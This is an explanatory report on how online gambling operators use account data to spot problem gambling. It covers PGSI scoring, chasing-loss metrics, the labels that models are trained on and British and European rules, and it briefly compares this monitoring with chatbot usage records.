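# Behavioural markers for detecting problematic chatbot use: lessons from online gambling

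## Gambling harm, account data and the duty to intervene

A behavioural marker of harm is a measurable pattern in an online service's records that is more common among people the service is harming. The idea comes mostly from online gambling. Gambling operators, which may be companies or state bodies, store the time and size of every deposit, bet and withdrawal. Software can search this account data for patterns such as repeated deposits in the middle of the night. Several European countries require operators, by law or as a licence condition, to run such searches and to intervene when they find signs of harm. Companies that run AI chatbots keep similar records, so the same method might identify people whose chatbot use is harming them.

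### Problem gambling and how surveys measure it

Problem gambling is gambling that causes significant harm or that a person can no longer control. Psychiatrists have a related diagnosis, gambling disorder, which *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (Tran, Wardle and colleagues, 2024) describes as a persistent pattern of gambling despite significant distress or impairment. Researchers can't have a clinician assess everyone in a population, so they use questionnaires to count problem gamblers.

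The most common questionnaire for problem gambling is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which has nine questions about the past 12 months. In the *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, run by the regulator, the Gambling Commission, the first question is whether people bet more than they could really afford to lose. Others cover going back to win back lost money, borrowing to gamble and feeling guilty. Each answer scores 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes", 2 for "most of the time" or 3 for "almost always", giving a total from 0 to 27. According to the Commission's *Exploring the relationship between gambling activities and Problem Gambling Severity Index*, a total of 1 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 7 is moderate risk, and 8 or more is problem gambling, where a person will have suffered some bad consequences and may have lost control.

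The PGSI cut-off of 8 is crude. The charity GambleAware (2022) points out that the PGSI was not designed as a clinical tool and that it gives every question the same weight. Someone who answers "sometimes" to eight questions scores 8, and so does someone who answers "almost always" to two and "most of the time" to a third, though the two could be very different people. The cut-off still matters because some research on account data uses it as the correct answer that a computer model has to predict.

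Tran and colleagues pooled 366 survey samples and estimated that 46% of the world's adults had gambled in the past year and that 1.4%, about 72 million people, had a gambling problem (with a margin of error from 54 to 93 million). Rates varied widely between products. Among people who bought lottery or raffle tickets, 2.0% had a gambling problem, compared with 15.8% of those who played online casino games or slots (with a margin from 10.7% to 21.6%). Many gamblers use several products, so we can't conclude from the second figure that online slots caused the problems. But gambling problems are still far more common among a slots site's customers than among a lottery's.

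These estimates rest on patchy data. The adult samples came from countries with 41% of the world's adults, and Tran and colleagues used the global average for regions without surveys. Even in a well-surveyed country, estimates vary between surveys. For 2024, a National Health Service survey put problem gambling in England at 1%, while the Gambling Commission's own survey put it at 2.7% across Great Britain, as SBC News (2026) reported. Both used the PGSI. The Gambling Commission's *Commission publishes third annual Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (2026) gives the latest figure, 2.4% for 2025, which the Commission regards as stable. The Commission cautions against comparing surveys that use different methods. That is reasonable, but an operator trying to work out how many of its customers it should be identifying still has estimates that differ by a factor of nearly three.

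### From the casino floor to the account

Playing a slot machine with cash leaves no record of who played, so for a long time the only way to spot problem gambling was to watch. Schellinck and Schrans (2011), in *Intelligent design*, list signs that casino staff could look for, such as kicking the machine, fetching more cash and playing until the venue closes. In their earlier research, combinations of such signs identified 86% of problem gamblers. But staff work shifts and have other jobs to do, and nobody sees all of one customer's visits. Some employees also fear an argument or don't want to report a big tipper.

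Schellinck and Schrans proposed using loyalty cards to detect problem gambling. Casinos already gave regular customers a card to insert in the machine in return for rewards, and each insertion tied a session of play to a person. Card records can't show on their own who has a problem, so the researchers surveyed a random sample of cardholders with a screening questionnaire such as the PGSI. They then built a model on part of the sample and tested it on the rest. This is still the basic method. The two ran a company that built such systems, so they weren't neutral about the method's merits. They also argued against waiting for problem gamblers to ask for help, because only 5% to 15% seek it from professionals.

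Online gamblers must log in to bet, so their bets can be linked to them without a card. In the 2000s, researchers at Harvard Medical School began to study the records of bwin, a European betting site. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviews early studies from this line of work, which profiled 40,499 sports bettors, 4,222 casino players and 3,441 poker players. Researchers valued account records for their accuracy, because people remember their gambling badly and in some studies understated their losses by more than half. But later research relied heavily on a few European operators and a few teams, and Delfabbro and colleagues found that relatively few studies had checked the account data against what gamblers reported.

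Commercial tools came next. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka) identified 11 of them, six built by operators and five by outside suppliers. Their public descriptions were general or promotional, and only one supplier had published sample code. Operators wanted such tools because risk scores are meant to direct attention to the customers who need it. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) notes that few customers choose to set their own limits, and a single limit for everybody either annoys people who are doing fine or is so high that many of those in trouble never reach it.

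Monitoring is also returning to gambling machines in physical venues. New British standards for these machines will make personal limits and real-time alerts to staff mandatory, according to *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory* (Evans, 2026).

### One customer, step by step

Marta is an invented customer of a British slots site. For four months she deposits £20 most Fridays and plays for an hour. Then, in one week in May, she logs in on four nights between one and four in the morning. On the worst night she deposits £50 six times, each time after her balance has reached zero, and her bank declines a seventh payment. Two days later she asks to withdraw £200 of winnings, cancels the request and loses the money. The account data is the operator's timestamped record of all these events.

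The operator's software reduces these entries to a few dozen numbers, called markers, such as deposits per day, the share of play after midnight, declined payments and cancelled withdrawals. It compares each marker with other customers' figures and with Marta's own earlier weeks, then combines them into a risk score. The formula may be a points table written by hand or a statistical model fitted to the records of past customers whose outcome the operator already knew, for example because they had asked the site to lock them out. Researchers call that known outcome the label. Marta's score climbs from 12 to 74 on a scale of 0 to 100. The operator has set its threshold at 70, so the system flags her.

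What happens then should depend on how strong the signs are. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) describes a ladder of responses:

- a pop-up or email that shows customers what they have spent or encourages them to use a limit;
- a phone call and details of where to find help;
- a requirement that the customer set a spending limit;
- a limit or a time-out that the operator imposes, with no more direct marketing or new bonus offers;
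- an end to the relationship.

A customer might get an email showing her losses for the month. If she ignores it and deposits again two nights later, an employee might call her. The operator then has to check whether the call changed her behaviour, and take stronger action if it didn't. An operator may start with a stronger step than an email if the signs of harm are serious enough.

Marta may be perfectly all right. Perhaps she is a nurse who has moved to night shifts and has been spending a work bonus. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that customers with identical records can face very different risks, because the operator can't see a customer's income, debts or state of mind, and usually can't see her bets on other sites.

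Researchers judge such a system by totals across many customers, because no single case can show whether it works. Suppose Marta's site has 10,000 customers, and 1,600 of them have a gambling problem. The system flags 1,000 people, of whom 600 have a gambling problem.

- The base rate is the share of all users who have the problem: 1,600 out of 10,000, or 16%.
- The hit rate is the share of people with the problem whom the system flags: 600 out of 1,600, or 37.5%.
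- Precision is the share of flagged people who have the problem: 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

If the operator lowers the threshold, it might flag 3,000 people and catch 1,100 of the 1,600. The hit rate rises to 69% and precision falls to 37%. Better models reduce this trade-off, but Ghaharian and colleagues don't expect any model to remove it. They also explain why a company's claim of "90% accuracy" means little by itself. If 10% of customers have a problem, a system that flags nobody is also 90% accurate.

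### What regulators require

A duty of care obliges a company to watch for harm to its users and act on it. Marionneau and colleagues list at least 11 European countries with legal provisions or principles of this kind for gambling: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The law generally requires operators to detect risky gambling but lets them decide how.

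The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* sets out the British licence rule, most of which has applied since September 2022. The accompanying guidance, last revised in August 2023, was still current in May 2026. Operators must monitor customers from the moment an account opens, using at least seven categories of indicator: amount spent, spending patterns, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, contact initiated by the customer, use of tools such as deposit limits, and account indicators such as failed deposits. When signs of harm are strong, automated systems must act in good time, and the operator must stop marketing and new bonus offers. Staff must review each automated decision, and the customer must be able to contest it.

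A breach can cost an operator its licence or a fine. In March 2025 the Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million, partly because the firm had failed to identify a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days as a person at possible risk. (The licence rule is a matter between operator and regulator; the High Court has held that companies owe the customers themselves no duty of care.)

The rule's weakness is that each operator defines for itself what counts as a "strong" indicator. In its guidance, the Gambling Commission complains that many firms have relied on deposit or loss thresholds far above what most people can afford. There is some evidence that high thresholds are a wider problem. Marionneau and colleagues cite an evaluation of two samples of sports bettors in which fewer than 1% ever crossed any risk threshold, well below most estimates of how many online gamblers are in difficulty.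 As a partial remedy, the British rule requires operators to check that they contact at least as many customers as the published rate of problem gambling for their product would suggest. This check can reveal that a firm contacts almost nobody, but not that it contacts many of the wrong people.

In July 2026 the Commission also moved to fill one of the gaps in Marta's record, her finances. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) sets out a plan for credit reference agencies to check very high spenders for signs of financial difficulty. The first stage covers the largest operators and, for most customers, applies to net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) above £5,000 in 24 hours. The final thresholds are lower, at £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, and lower again for people under 25. When the Commission announced the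 plan, it had not set a date for the first stage, and it promised not to punish operators in the early stages for failing to act on a result.

Other countries divide the work differently. In 2024 the Dutch regulator published a list of specific signals, including more than six hours of gambling in a 24-hour period, deposits by credit card or e-wallet, and a bank transfer that fails for lack of funds. Germany requires licensed operators to have an algorithm-based system for identifying potential gambling problems. Sweden expects operators to monitor play and contact customers who show signs of excessive gambling. Austria's monopoly provider must check whether customers it suspects of gambling too much can afford it. The French regulator has recommended indicators that include spending, time and attempts to find help.

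Europe now has a common minimum too: the standard EN 18144, set out in iTeh Standards' *Online gambling*. It was published in November 2025, and national standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it. It lists nine markers: stakes, speed of play, deposits, cancelled withdrawals, contact from the player, time, choice of products, use of protective tools, and losses. Operators who follow it must compare players both with the population and with their own past behaviour. But regulators are free to ignore the standard, and it gives no advice on what to do about a player who looks at risk. It also sets no thresholds, which are probably harder to agree on than the markers, and its drafters accept that any limit will produce false positives.

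### Why chatbots invite the comparison

A chatbot company is in much the same position as Marta's slots site. Messages usually arrive through an account and carry a time, so the company can count hours, late nights and daily returns as easily as an operator counts deposits. Use is also uneven: most people ask a few questions and leave, while a small minority talk for hours a day. Some companies have begun to flag conversations that suggest distress or dependence. Their records are richer than a gambling operator's in one respect, because people tell chatbots how they feel. But chat logs contain no losses to add up, and a long night of messages might involve a personal crisis, a love affair or help with a tax return.

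## What gambling accounts record and which patterns go with harm

Researchers have built many markers from gambling account data, often with several names for the same thing. Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff (2025), in *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response*, reviewed 68 studies, merged the duplicates and sorted the resulting 65 categories into five families: play, payment, engagement, use of protection tools, and profile. Most markers are simple counts or sums. They are much harder to interpret than to calculate, because people who gamble without problems also show most of these behaviours now and then.

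### Five families of markers

Play markers describe the betting itself. The most common is bet amount, which 34 of the 43 studies that tried to predict harm used in some form, such as a total or an average. Net loss is the money staked minus the money won. Bet intensity can be measured as the number of bets per day on which the person bet. High values may point to harm because heavy bettors usually lose more and fast betting leaves little time to reconsider.

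Payment markers describe money going in and out of the account, including the number and total value of deposits and how many fail. A declined deposit may mean that the customer has run out of money, although companies also reject payments that look suspicious. A cancelled withdrawal, like Marta's, may mean that the customer tried to put winnings out of reach and couldn't stick to it. (Great Britain has banned gambling sites from letting customers cancel withdrawals, as Ghaharian and colleagues note in their paper on benchmarks.) The 2025 review scored each marker by the number and quality of the studies behind it, and five of the top ten were payment markers. The reviewers devised the scoring rules themselves and admit that the rules are subjective.

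Engagement markers cover when, how often and how widely a person plays, such as the number of days with at least one bet, the share of play late at night, and the number of different products used. Delfabbro and colleagues say night play might matter because people may be hiding their gambling from others or may be unable to stop.

Session length also belongs to this family, but researchers have to decide from the bet times where each session ends. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling*, end a session when more than 15 minutes pass without a bet. The European standard EN 18144, as iTeh Standards presents it, uses five minutes. A player who takes a ten-minute break between bets has therefore played one session under the first rule and two under the second.

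Markers of tool use count how often a customer sets, raises or removes a deposit limit, or takes a time-out. These counts are hard to interpret, because a customer may set a limit out of worry or mere caution, and may remove it after losing control or because it was too low. Regulators recommend monitoring tool use and contact with customer service, but Ghaharian and colleagues found little good research to support either. They suggest that operators may be ahead of academics in this area, because academics often can't get the data.

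The last family, profile, consists of age, gender, country and registration date, which aren't behaviour. Age appeared in 23 of the 43 predictive studies and gender in 21, both more often than the number of deposits. There is some reason to include them, since Auer and Griffiths cite a survey of online poker players in which being male and being under 28 were among the main risk factors for problem gambling. But a model that uses age and gender can give a young man a higher risk score than an older woman with an identical betting record.

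### Chasing losses, from symptom to number

Chasing losses means gambling more, or depositing again, to win back money already lost. It is one of nine criteria for gambling disorder in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which describes it as often returning another day to get even. A clinician can ask a patient about this, but an operator sees only that a bet followed a loss, which is true of almost everyone who plays slots. Researchers therefore have to decide how much extra betting counts as chasing and how soon after the loss it has to come. Auer and Griffiths point out that the DSM-5 specifies neither, and that its wording leaves out people who chase within a single sitting.

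Two earlier studies of French lottery players had counted either three deposits within 12 hours or a deposit less than an hour after a bet. Auer and Griffiths thought 12 hours was too long for casino games, so they devised five metrics and tested them on 16,771 customers of a European online casino who had gambled in December 2021. Three of the metrics use a Spearman correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how consistently one quantity rises (or falls, if the number is negative) as another rises.

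- Within-session chasing: number the bets in a session in order and correlate that order with the size of the bets, then average over the player's sessions. A positive value means that bets grow as the session goes on.
- Across-session chasing: correlate the result of each session (winnings minus stakes, so a loss is negative) with the total staked in the next session, if the two fall within 24 hours.
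- Across-days chasing: do the same with whole days, using only consecutive ones.
- Account depletion: take the share of sessions that end with less than €5 in the account.
- Frequent session deposits: take the share of sessions with more than one deposit.

Chasing produces a negative number in the second and third metrics. Suppose a player loses £10, £40 and £100 in three sessions and stakes £50, £120 and £300 respectively in the session after each. The next stake rises as the result gets worse, so the correlation is −1.

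Auer and Griffiths then compared players whom the casino's monitoring software had rated as low, medium or high risk.

| Metric | Value if players chase | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-session chasing | Positive | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Across-session chasing | Negative | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Across-days chasing | Negative | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Account depletion | High | 69% | 65% | 64% |
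| Frequent session deposits | High | 5% | 13% | 18% |

Only frequent session deposits followed the expected pattern. The within-session figures were practically zero in all three groups and differed significantly between them only because the sample was so large. The across-session figures moved slightly in the expected direction as risk rose, but they stayed positive, so even high-risk players tended to stake a little less after a bad session. The across-days figures did not differ significantly.

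Account depletion showed the opposite of the expected pattern, and Auer and Griffiths concluded that it is not a suitable measure of chasing. This may be because many casual players deposit £10, play until it is gone and log off. But the marker may still be useful for detecting harm. In another study by the same researchers, which Delfabbro and colleagues summarise, people whose PGSI answers indicated problem gambling emptied their accounts more often than other players. The result seems to depend on how researchers decide who is at risk.

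The success of frequent session deposits as a marker calls for similar caution. The players were rated by commercial software that Auer had developed, and its score already took into account the amount spent and the number of failed deposits. People who deposit repeatedly usually spend more, so they would tend to score higher whether or not they were chasing losses. High-risk players also made about 25 deposits in 39 sessions, compared with 4 deposits in 21 sessions for low-risk players, so some of their deposits would fall in the same session by chance. However, evidence that doesn't rely on the software also links repeat deposits to harm. The study that used PGSI answers found more of them among problem gamblers, and in the poker survey, making three deposits within 12 hours was a risk factor. Repeat depositing is probably a real marker of harm, though nobody can be sure that each new deposit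 is an attempt to win back the last one.

The metric also depends on how sessions are defined. Marta deposited £50 six times in one night. If she never paused for more than 15 minutes, all six deposits fall in one session, which the metric counts. If she took a 20-minute break each time her balance reached zero, each deposit falls in a separate session, and the metric counts none of them.

If a player stakes exactly £1 on every spin, the bet-size metric is undefined because there is no variation to correlate. Auer and Griffiths included only players for whom they could compute all five metrics, so their study excluded anyone who always bet the same amount, however often that person deposited again.

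Other attempts to find chasing in account data have had mixed results. Delfabbro and colleagues describe a study of a Belgian dice game in which players tended to stop after losses and raised their stakes after wins, though those who continued after a loss played faster. In another study, people gambled less after an immediate loss but more once losses had built up over a longer period. If that is the usual pattern, metrics that compare one session or day with the next will miss much of the chasing.

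### The other eight symptoms

Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, tried to find a stand-in in account records for each of the nine criteria, at least four of which are required for a diagnosis. They used the first three months of records from 982 British customers who joined the betting site Unibet in late 2017 and played for at least three weeks. Catania worked for Unibet's owner, Kindred, which gave the researchers access to messages between customers and staff as well as bets and payments.

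| DSM-5 criterion | Stand-in in the account data | Result among 982 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with gambling | Hours, active days, daily deposits, contacts with staff | On average 126 hours and 50 active days in three months |
| Needing to bet more for the same excitement | Growth in active days and deposits | Weekly deposits rose fourfold on average |
| Restlessness or irritability when cutting down | Abusive messages to staff | 11 customers |
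| Failed attempts to stop or cut back | Removing a limit or other tool; cancelling withdrawals | 9 removed a tool at least twice; 39 cancelled withdrawals |
| Gambling when distressed | Mentions of this in messages to staff | None |
| Chasing losses | Highest deposit divided by first deposit | Threefold on average; no increase for almost 30% |
| Lying about gambling | Statements to staff that contradict the record | None |
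| Risking or losing a relationship, job or education | Someone else asks the site to close the account | A handful of cases |
| Relying on others for money | Number of credit cards; requests for bonuses | 12 customers asked for a bonus more than ten times |

Account records showed no sign of lying or of gambling to escape distress. They showed damage to relationships only when a partner, relative or friend contacted the site, which very few did. These are some of the most serious signs of the disorder.

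Several of the other measures are only loose stand-ins for the DSM-5 criteria. Preoccupation means persistent thoughts about gambling, but the stand-in is hours played. A person who thinks all week about one Saturday bet would score low, while a retired person who plays bingo every afternoon might score high. A loan from a parent usually reaches the site as an ordinary deposit, so the account doesn't show that the money was borrowed. The chasing measure doesn't include losses, so a new customer who deposits £10 to try the site and £30 later has a ratio of three, even if they won with the first £10.

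Catania and Griffiths used software to group customers with similar values. About two-thirds had low values on every measure, and a third had moderately raised ones. Nine customers stood out for abusive messages and requests for bonuses, and three for very large deposits. The researchers suggested that these 12 people, 1.2% of the sample, might be the problem gamblers, because a British survey had found a similar rate (0.9%) in the population. This argument is weak because the customers in the sample gambled on more than half of all days, so their rate of problem gambling should be well above the national one. Nobody gave them a questionnaire to check which of them were problem gamblers.

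### How much, how erratic and how changed

Any of these quantities can become a marker in three ways. A level marker measures the amount, such as £450 lost this month. A variability marker measures how erratic the behaviour is, and a change marker compares a person's behaviour with their own past behaviour.

Level markers are the easiest to compute and explain, but a fixed threshold misjudges both rich and poor customers. Suppose a site flags anyone who loses more than £500 in a month. It will flag a lawyer who takes home £7,000 and loses £700, which is 10% of her income, but miss a cleaner who takes home £1,500 and loses £450, which is 30%. Lowering the threshold to £400 would catch the cleaner, along with many more people like the lawyer. Ghaharian and colleagues cite the Gambling Commission's observation that high-risk players exist at all stake levels. The obvious remedy is to measure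 losses as a share of income, which was among the more reliable indicators of risk in one analysis that Delfabbro and colleagues review, but operators rarely know what their customers earn.

Variability markers need no information about income. Suppose two people each stake £700 in a week. One stakes £100 every day. The other stakes £10, £20, £50, £120 and £500 on successive days, then nothing for two days. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily figures typically lie from their average, is zero for the first person and about £168 for the second. Delfabbro and colleagues call this kind of build-up and crash a "saw-tooth" pattern, and report that it was more common among higher-risk gamblers. The crash may happen because the money runs out, but it may also happen because a football tournament ends. Someone who bets only on Saturdays will also look erratic in any daily measure.

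To create a change marker, an operator might divide this month's losses by the customer's monthly average over the previous six months. If the cleaner normally loses £50 a month, her £450 loss stands out because it is nine times her average. Another method is to fit a straight line through a person's daily stakes and use its slope, which is positive if the stakes are growing. Research on this trend is less consistent. Some studies found rising stakes among people who later closed their accounts, while others found that the slope was one of the less reliable markers.

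Change markers have their own errors. A customer who gets a pay rise may bet more without any trouble, as the drafters of EN 18144 point out. New customers have no past betting to compare with. Someone who has lost far too much every month for two years shows no change, so a system that tracks only change would miss some of the people in the deepest trouble. This is a good reason for the standard to also require a comparison with the population. The standard also calls for operators to consider markers together, for example by adding up points. It is voluntary, but SBC News' *Landmark EGBA player safety initiative comes to fruition* (2026) reports that the European Betting and Gaming Association, an industry body, and its members treat it as a necessary baseline.

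Some researchers are trying to identify risk without relying on how much people spend. *Identifying High-Risk Players in Online Casinos* analysed 8 million daily betting records from 128,547 people and sorted them into groups using measures of volatility, escalation and unusual behaviour. This avoids the problem of the lawyer and the cleaner, but the software had no information about who was in difficulty. The method can find people who bet erratically, but someone still has to check whether they are being harmed.

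### The same marker on different products

A marker can also depend on what a person plays. Slots offer a new bet every few seconds at any hour, while a weekly lottery holds only one draw a week. A slots player will therefore tend to bet more often, have more chances to run out of money mid-session and play more late at night than a lottery player, even if both have their gambling equally under control.

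Ghaharian and colleagues summarise a study of 100,000 British customers of one gambling site. The researchers counted markers of harm for each customer and compared them with the products that customer used. Visits to the bonus page and gambling at unusual hours were most strongly associated with slots, live roulette and other live table games. Repeat deposits within a session were prominent among players of slots, live blackjack and live roulette, and among people who placed combination bets during a match. Changes to protection settings varied little between products.

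There are at least three possible explanations. Fast, continuous games may cause people to lose control. People who already have a problem may prefer those games. Or the way these games work may lead to more deposits and late nights without any extra harm. The 100,000-customer study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no questionnaire or other independent measure of harm. A follow-up with PGSI scores found that people with gambling problems played more often and used a wider range of products, especially casino games. This makes it less likely that the third explanation fully accounts for the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the games cause problems or attract people who already have them.

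An operator could build a separate model for each product, so that it compares slots players only with other slots players. Ghaharian and colleagues cite evidence that such models may work better. But if a game harms a large share of its players, the typical player is not a healthy standard, and a customer in serious trouble may look average.

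## What the models are trained to predict

Whether a marker looks useful depends on the label researchers test it against. When monitoring software assigned the label, account depletion was slightly less common among high-risk players. When Auer and Griffiths (2022) used PGSI scores as the label in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, depletion was more common among problem gamblers, who ended 78% of their sessions with less than €5 in the account, compared with 65% for other players.

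Researchers don't have clinical diagnoses for whole customer bases, so they have to rely on stand-ins (Deng, Lesch and Clark, 2019). Of the 31 academic studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed, 12 used survey answers such as PGSI scores, five used self-exclusion and ten sorted customers into clusters. A model learns to predict the stand-in it is trained on. If many customers exclude themselves because the site has annoyed them, a model trained on self-exclusion will partly learn to recognise annoyed customers.

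### Self-exclusion and closed accounts

Self-exclusion is a user's own request to be locked out of a service for a set period. It is a convenient label because operators already record it for every customer, but it matches problem gambling badly. PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017) surveyed 10,635 customers of four large British betting sites and found 675 "self-defined" problem gamblers, meaning people whose own answers added up to a PGSI score of 8 or more. Of these, 538 (80%) had never self-excluded, so a model trained on self-exclusion would treat them as examples of customers without a problem. Only 31% of past self-excluders were problem gamblers.

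The 31% figure probably understates how well self-exclusion indicates problem gambling. The PGSI covers the past 12 months, while PwC asked whether people had ever self-excluded, so some may have had a serious problem and recovered. PwC also surveyed only active customers, which would have left out many people who were excluded from those sites at the time. Another 50% of past self-excluders were at moderate risk, and 31% is still about six times the rate of problem gambling among the other respondents. Self-exclusion is correlated with problem gambling, but too weakly to be used as a substitute measure of it.

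Many people also self-exclude before the operator knows much about them. *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) examined 7,732 British customers of Unibet who had self-excluded for six months. About half had registered less than a week earlier, and 19% had been active for less than 24 hours. The study compared them with 141 customers whose accounts Unibet had closed because they told staff they were addicted. On average, those 141 had spent at least three times as much as the self-excluders, however long the self-excluders had been customers. Catania and Griffiths concluded that self-excluders are too varied to treat as one group.

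The spending comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who leaves on the first day has had little time to spend anything. A short history also doesn't rule out a gambling problem. A person who has already lost heavily elsewhere may open an account during a relapse, regret it and self-exclude the next morning. The label is then correct, but a model can learn almost nothing from the account's one evening of data.

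Other gamblers self-exclude for reasons that have little to do with harm. Catania and Griffiths cite one study in which 26% of self-excluders were annoyed with the operator, and another in which 23% had made no deposit in the previous year.

Account closure has the same weakness. Among 679 bwin customers who gave a reason for closing their accounts, 32% reported gambling problems, 52% had lost interest and 17% were unhappy with the service. One remedy is to count only people who say that gambling was the reason. According to Auer and Griffiths, *Online Problem Gambling* did this with 5,000 self-excluders. This excludes people who lost interest or disliked the service, but it also excludes people who left because of their gambling and don't say so.

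When an operator closes an account, the customer may even have been winning. In interviews reported in *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, several gamblers said that betting companies had banned or restricted them after they did well. An exclusion that follows an investigation by staff is probably a better label. One operator gave PwC the records of 36 customers it had excluded after such investigations and 50 who had excluded themselves. PwC's model, trained on PGSI scores, flagged 69% of the first group and 54% of the second at its middle threshold. Both groups are small, though, and a model trained on staff decisions would learn to recognise only the kinds of cases that staff already notice.

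### Limit changes and clusters

Some researchers use players' limits as the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. In one study reviewed by Marionneau and colleagues, researchers tried to predict which of 70,789 players would change their loss limit in the next three months. PwC asked customers which protective tools they had ever used, and its counts help in judging whether using each tool is a good label for problem gambling.

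| Tool or service ever used | Share of its users who were problem gamblers (precision) | Share of problem gamblers who had used it (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit limit | 12% | 49% |
| Time limit | 21% | 5% |
| Time-out | 24% | 9% |
| Self-exclusion | 31% | 20% |
| Gamblers Anonymous | 66% | 3% |

Flagging everyone who had used a deposit limit would identify about half of the problem gamblers, but 88% of the people who had used one were not problem gamblers. Contact with Gamblers Anonymous is a much stronger sign of problem gambling, but only 29 people in the survey reported it. Raising or removing a limit may be a better sign of trouble than setting one, but PwC didn't ask about them separately.

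Clustering needs no label, so researchers have to decide which group looks harmed. Marionneau and colleagues object that there are no empirically defined limits for separating the groups, so each team has to justify its own.

Auer and Griffiths sorted 945 casino players into five clusters and used their PGSI scores to check how many problem gamblers each cluster contained. Players in the cluster that looked riskiest were younger, deposited more often per session and nearly always played until their accounts were empty. In that cluster, 43% were problem gamblers, compared with 10% to 25% in the others. Labelling everyone in it a problem gambler would have been wrong for about 57% of them and would have missed half of the problem gamblers in the sample.

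### Questionnaire scores

A questionnaire is the most direct of these labels because it asks people about harm. Its first weakness is that most people don't answer. PwC emailed more than 160,000 customers, offered them a chance to win an iPad, and got replies from 6.5%. Only 21% of those who replied were under 30, compared with 35% of the operators' customers, and 49% had played casino games, compared with 14%. (PwC had invited only active customers, which explains part of the second gap.)

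People who answer without an invitation may be even more unusual. The 945 casino players had found the PGSI in the site's responsible gambling section, where worried customers are more likely to look, and 26% of them were problem gamblers, compared with 6% in PwC's survey. A Swedish survey, *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*, is similarly skewed, as 4% of respondents had self-excluded, about eight times the share among Swedish adults. A model trained on worried volunteers may do worse with people who have a problem and don't admit it.

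Some people also answer carelessly. Of the 1,287 casino players who originally completed the PGSI, 60 answered "almost always" to all nine questions, which gave them the maximum score of 27, while only eight scored 26. Auer and Griffiths suspected that many of the 60 hadn't read the questions. After they removed everyone with a very short response time, only 11 of the 60 remained.

Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, set a minimum completion time of one minute for customers of a North American site, which excluded 519 of 2,130 respondents. A 90-second minimum would have left only 378 people. A minimum can also exclude honest answers, because someone with no gambling problem can read nine short questions and truthfully answer "never" to each in 50 seconds. Of the 519 people excluded, 201 had scored zero.

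Self-reports depend on memory, even when respondents are careful. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2023) compared casino customers' estimates of their deposits over the past 30 days with their account records. Only 17.5% of the 658 estimates were exactly right and only 26% were within 10%, although the median estimate of €230 was close to the true median of €226. Among the tenth of customers who deposited the most, 56% guessed too low and 11% too high.

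Even these results overstate how accurately people remember their deposits. The researchers had first discarded 870 of the 1,563 estimates because they came from people who had deposited money but reported depositing none. Some of those people may not have bothered to answer properly. The PGSI has no question about amounts, but it does have one about whether people bet more than they could afford, and heavy gamblers who underestimate their deposits may well answer it too favourably.

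Survey answers and gambling records can be hard to match. *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers’ Understanding of Past & Future Spending* describes a survey of a gambling venue's customers who had supposedly played there in the past 30 days. The researchers invited 4,301 people and got usable answers from 187, but 43 of those had no recorded play in that period.

### Past harm and future harm

Suppose Marta, the slots customer who had a bad week in May, fills in the PGSI on 1 July 2026. Her answers cover the past 12 months, which include May, and she scores 11. Researchers then match her score to her account data for the previous 30 days, which is June. But the bad week frightened Marta, and she locked herself out of her account for most of June. Her data therefore trains the model to associate a quiet month with problem gambling.

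In the 2022 casino study, problem gamblers had bet less than half as much as other players in the 30 days before they answered the questionnaire (€3,253 on average, compared with €7,032) and had played on fewer days. Auer and Griffiths think the most likely explanation is that 46% of the problem gamblers had taken a break from play during that month, compared with 12% of the others. In their 2026 study, they defend the 30-day window by arguing that operators have no reason to contact someone who stopped playing months ago. That is sensible for an operator, but the questionnaire also covers the previous 11 months, which the model has no data on.

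If the researchers used Marta's data for the full year, the periods would match, but the model would still identify harm that had already happened. To forecast harm, they would have to use her record up to 30 April to predict what she would do in May. Marionneau and colleagues found that only 13 of the 31 studies they reviewed forecast anything, usually just for the following day. Those that used questionnaires still matched the answers to behaviour from the same period, which the reviewers say tests how people judge their own past gambling.

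Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, used the records of 25,720 customers in six countries from November and December 2020 to try to forecast who would self-exclude in January 2021. The 414 people who did so self-excluded between one and 59 days after their last day of play in December. They tended to have changed their limits more often, used more payment methods, made more deposits per session and played more types of game than the other customers.

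Past self-exclusion was also a strong predictor. Among customers who had self-excluded in the previous 30 days, 12.7% did so again in January, compared with 1.5% of the rest. But flagging only these customers would have found just 26 of the 414 who self-excluded that month. The forecast is also limited because self-exclusion is an imperfect measure of harm. The share of customers who self-excluded ranged from 1.1% in Germany to 6.2% in Spain, and harm seems unlikely to have differed that much. Local rules and the way each site presents the tool may explain some of the gap.

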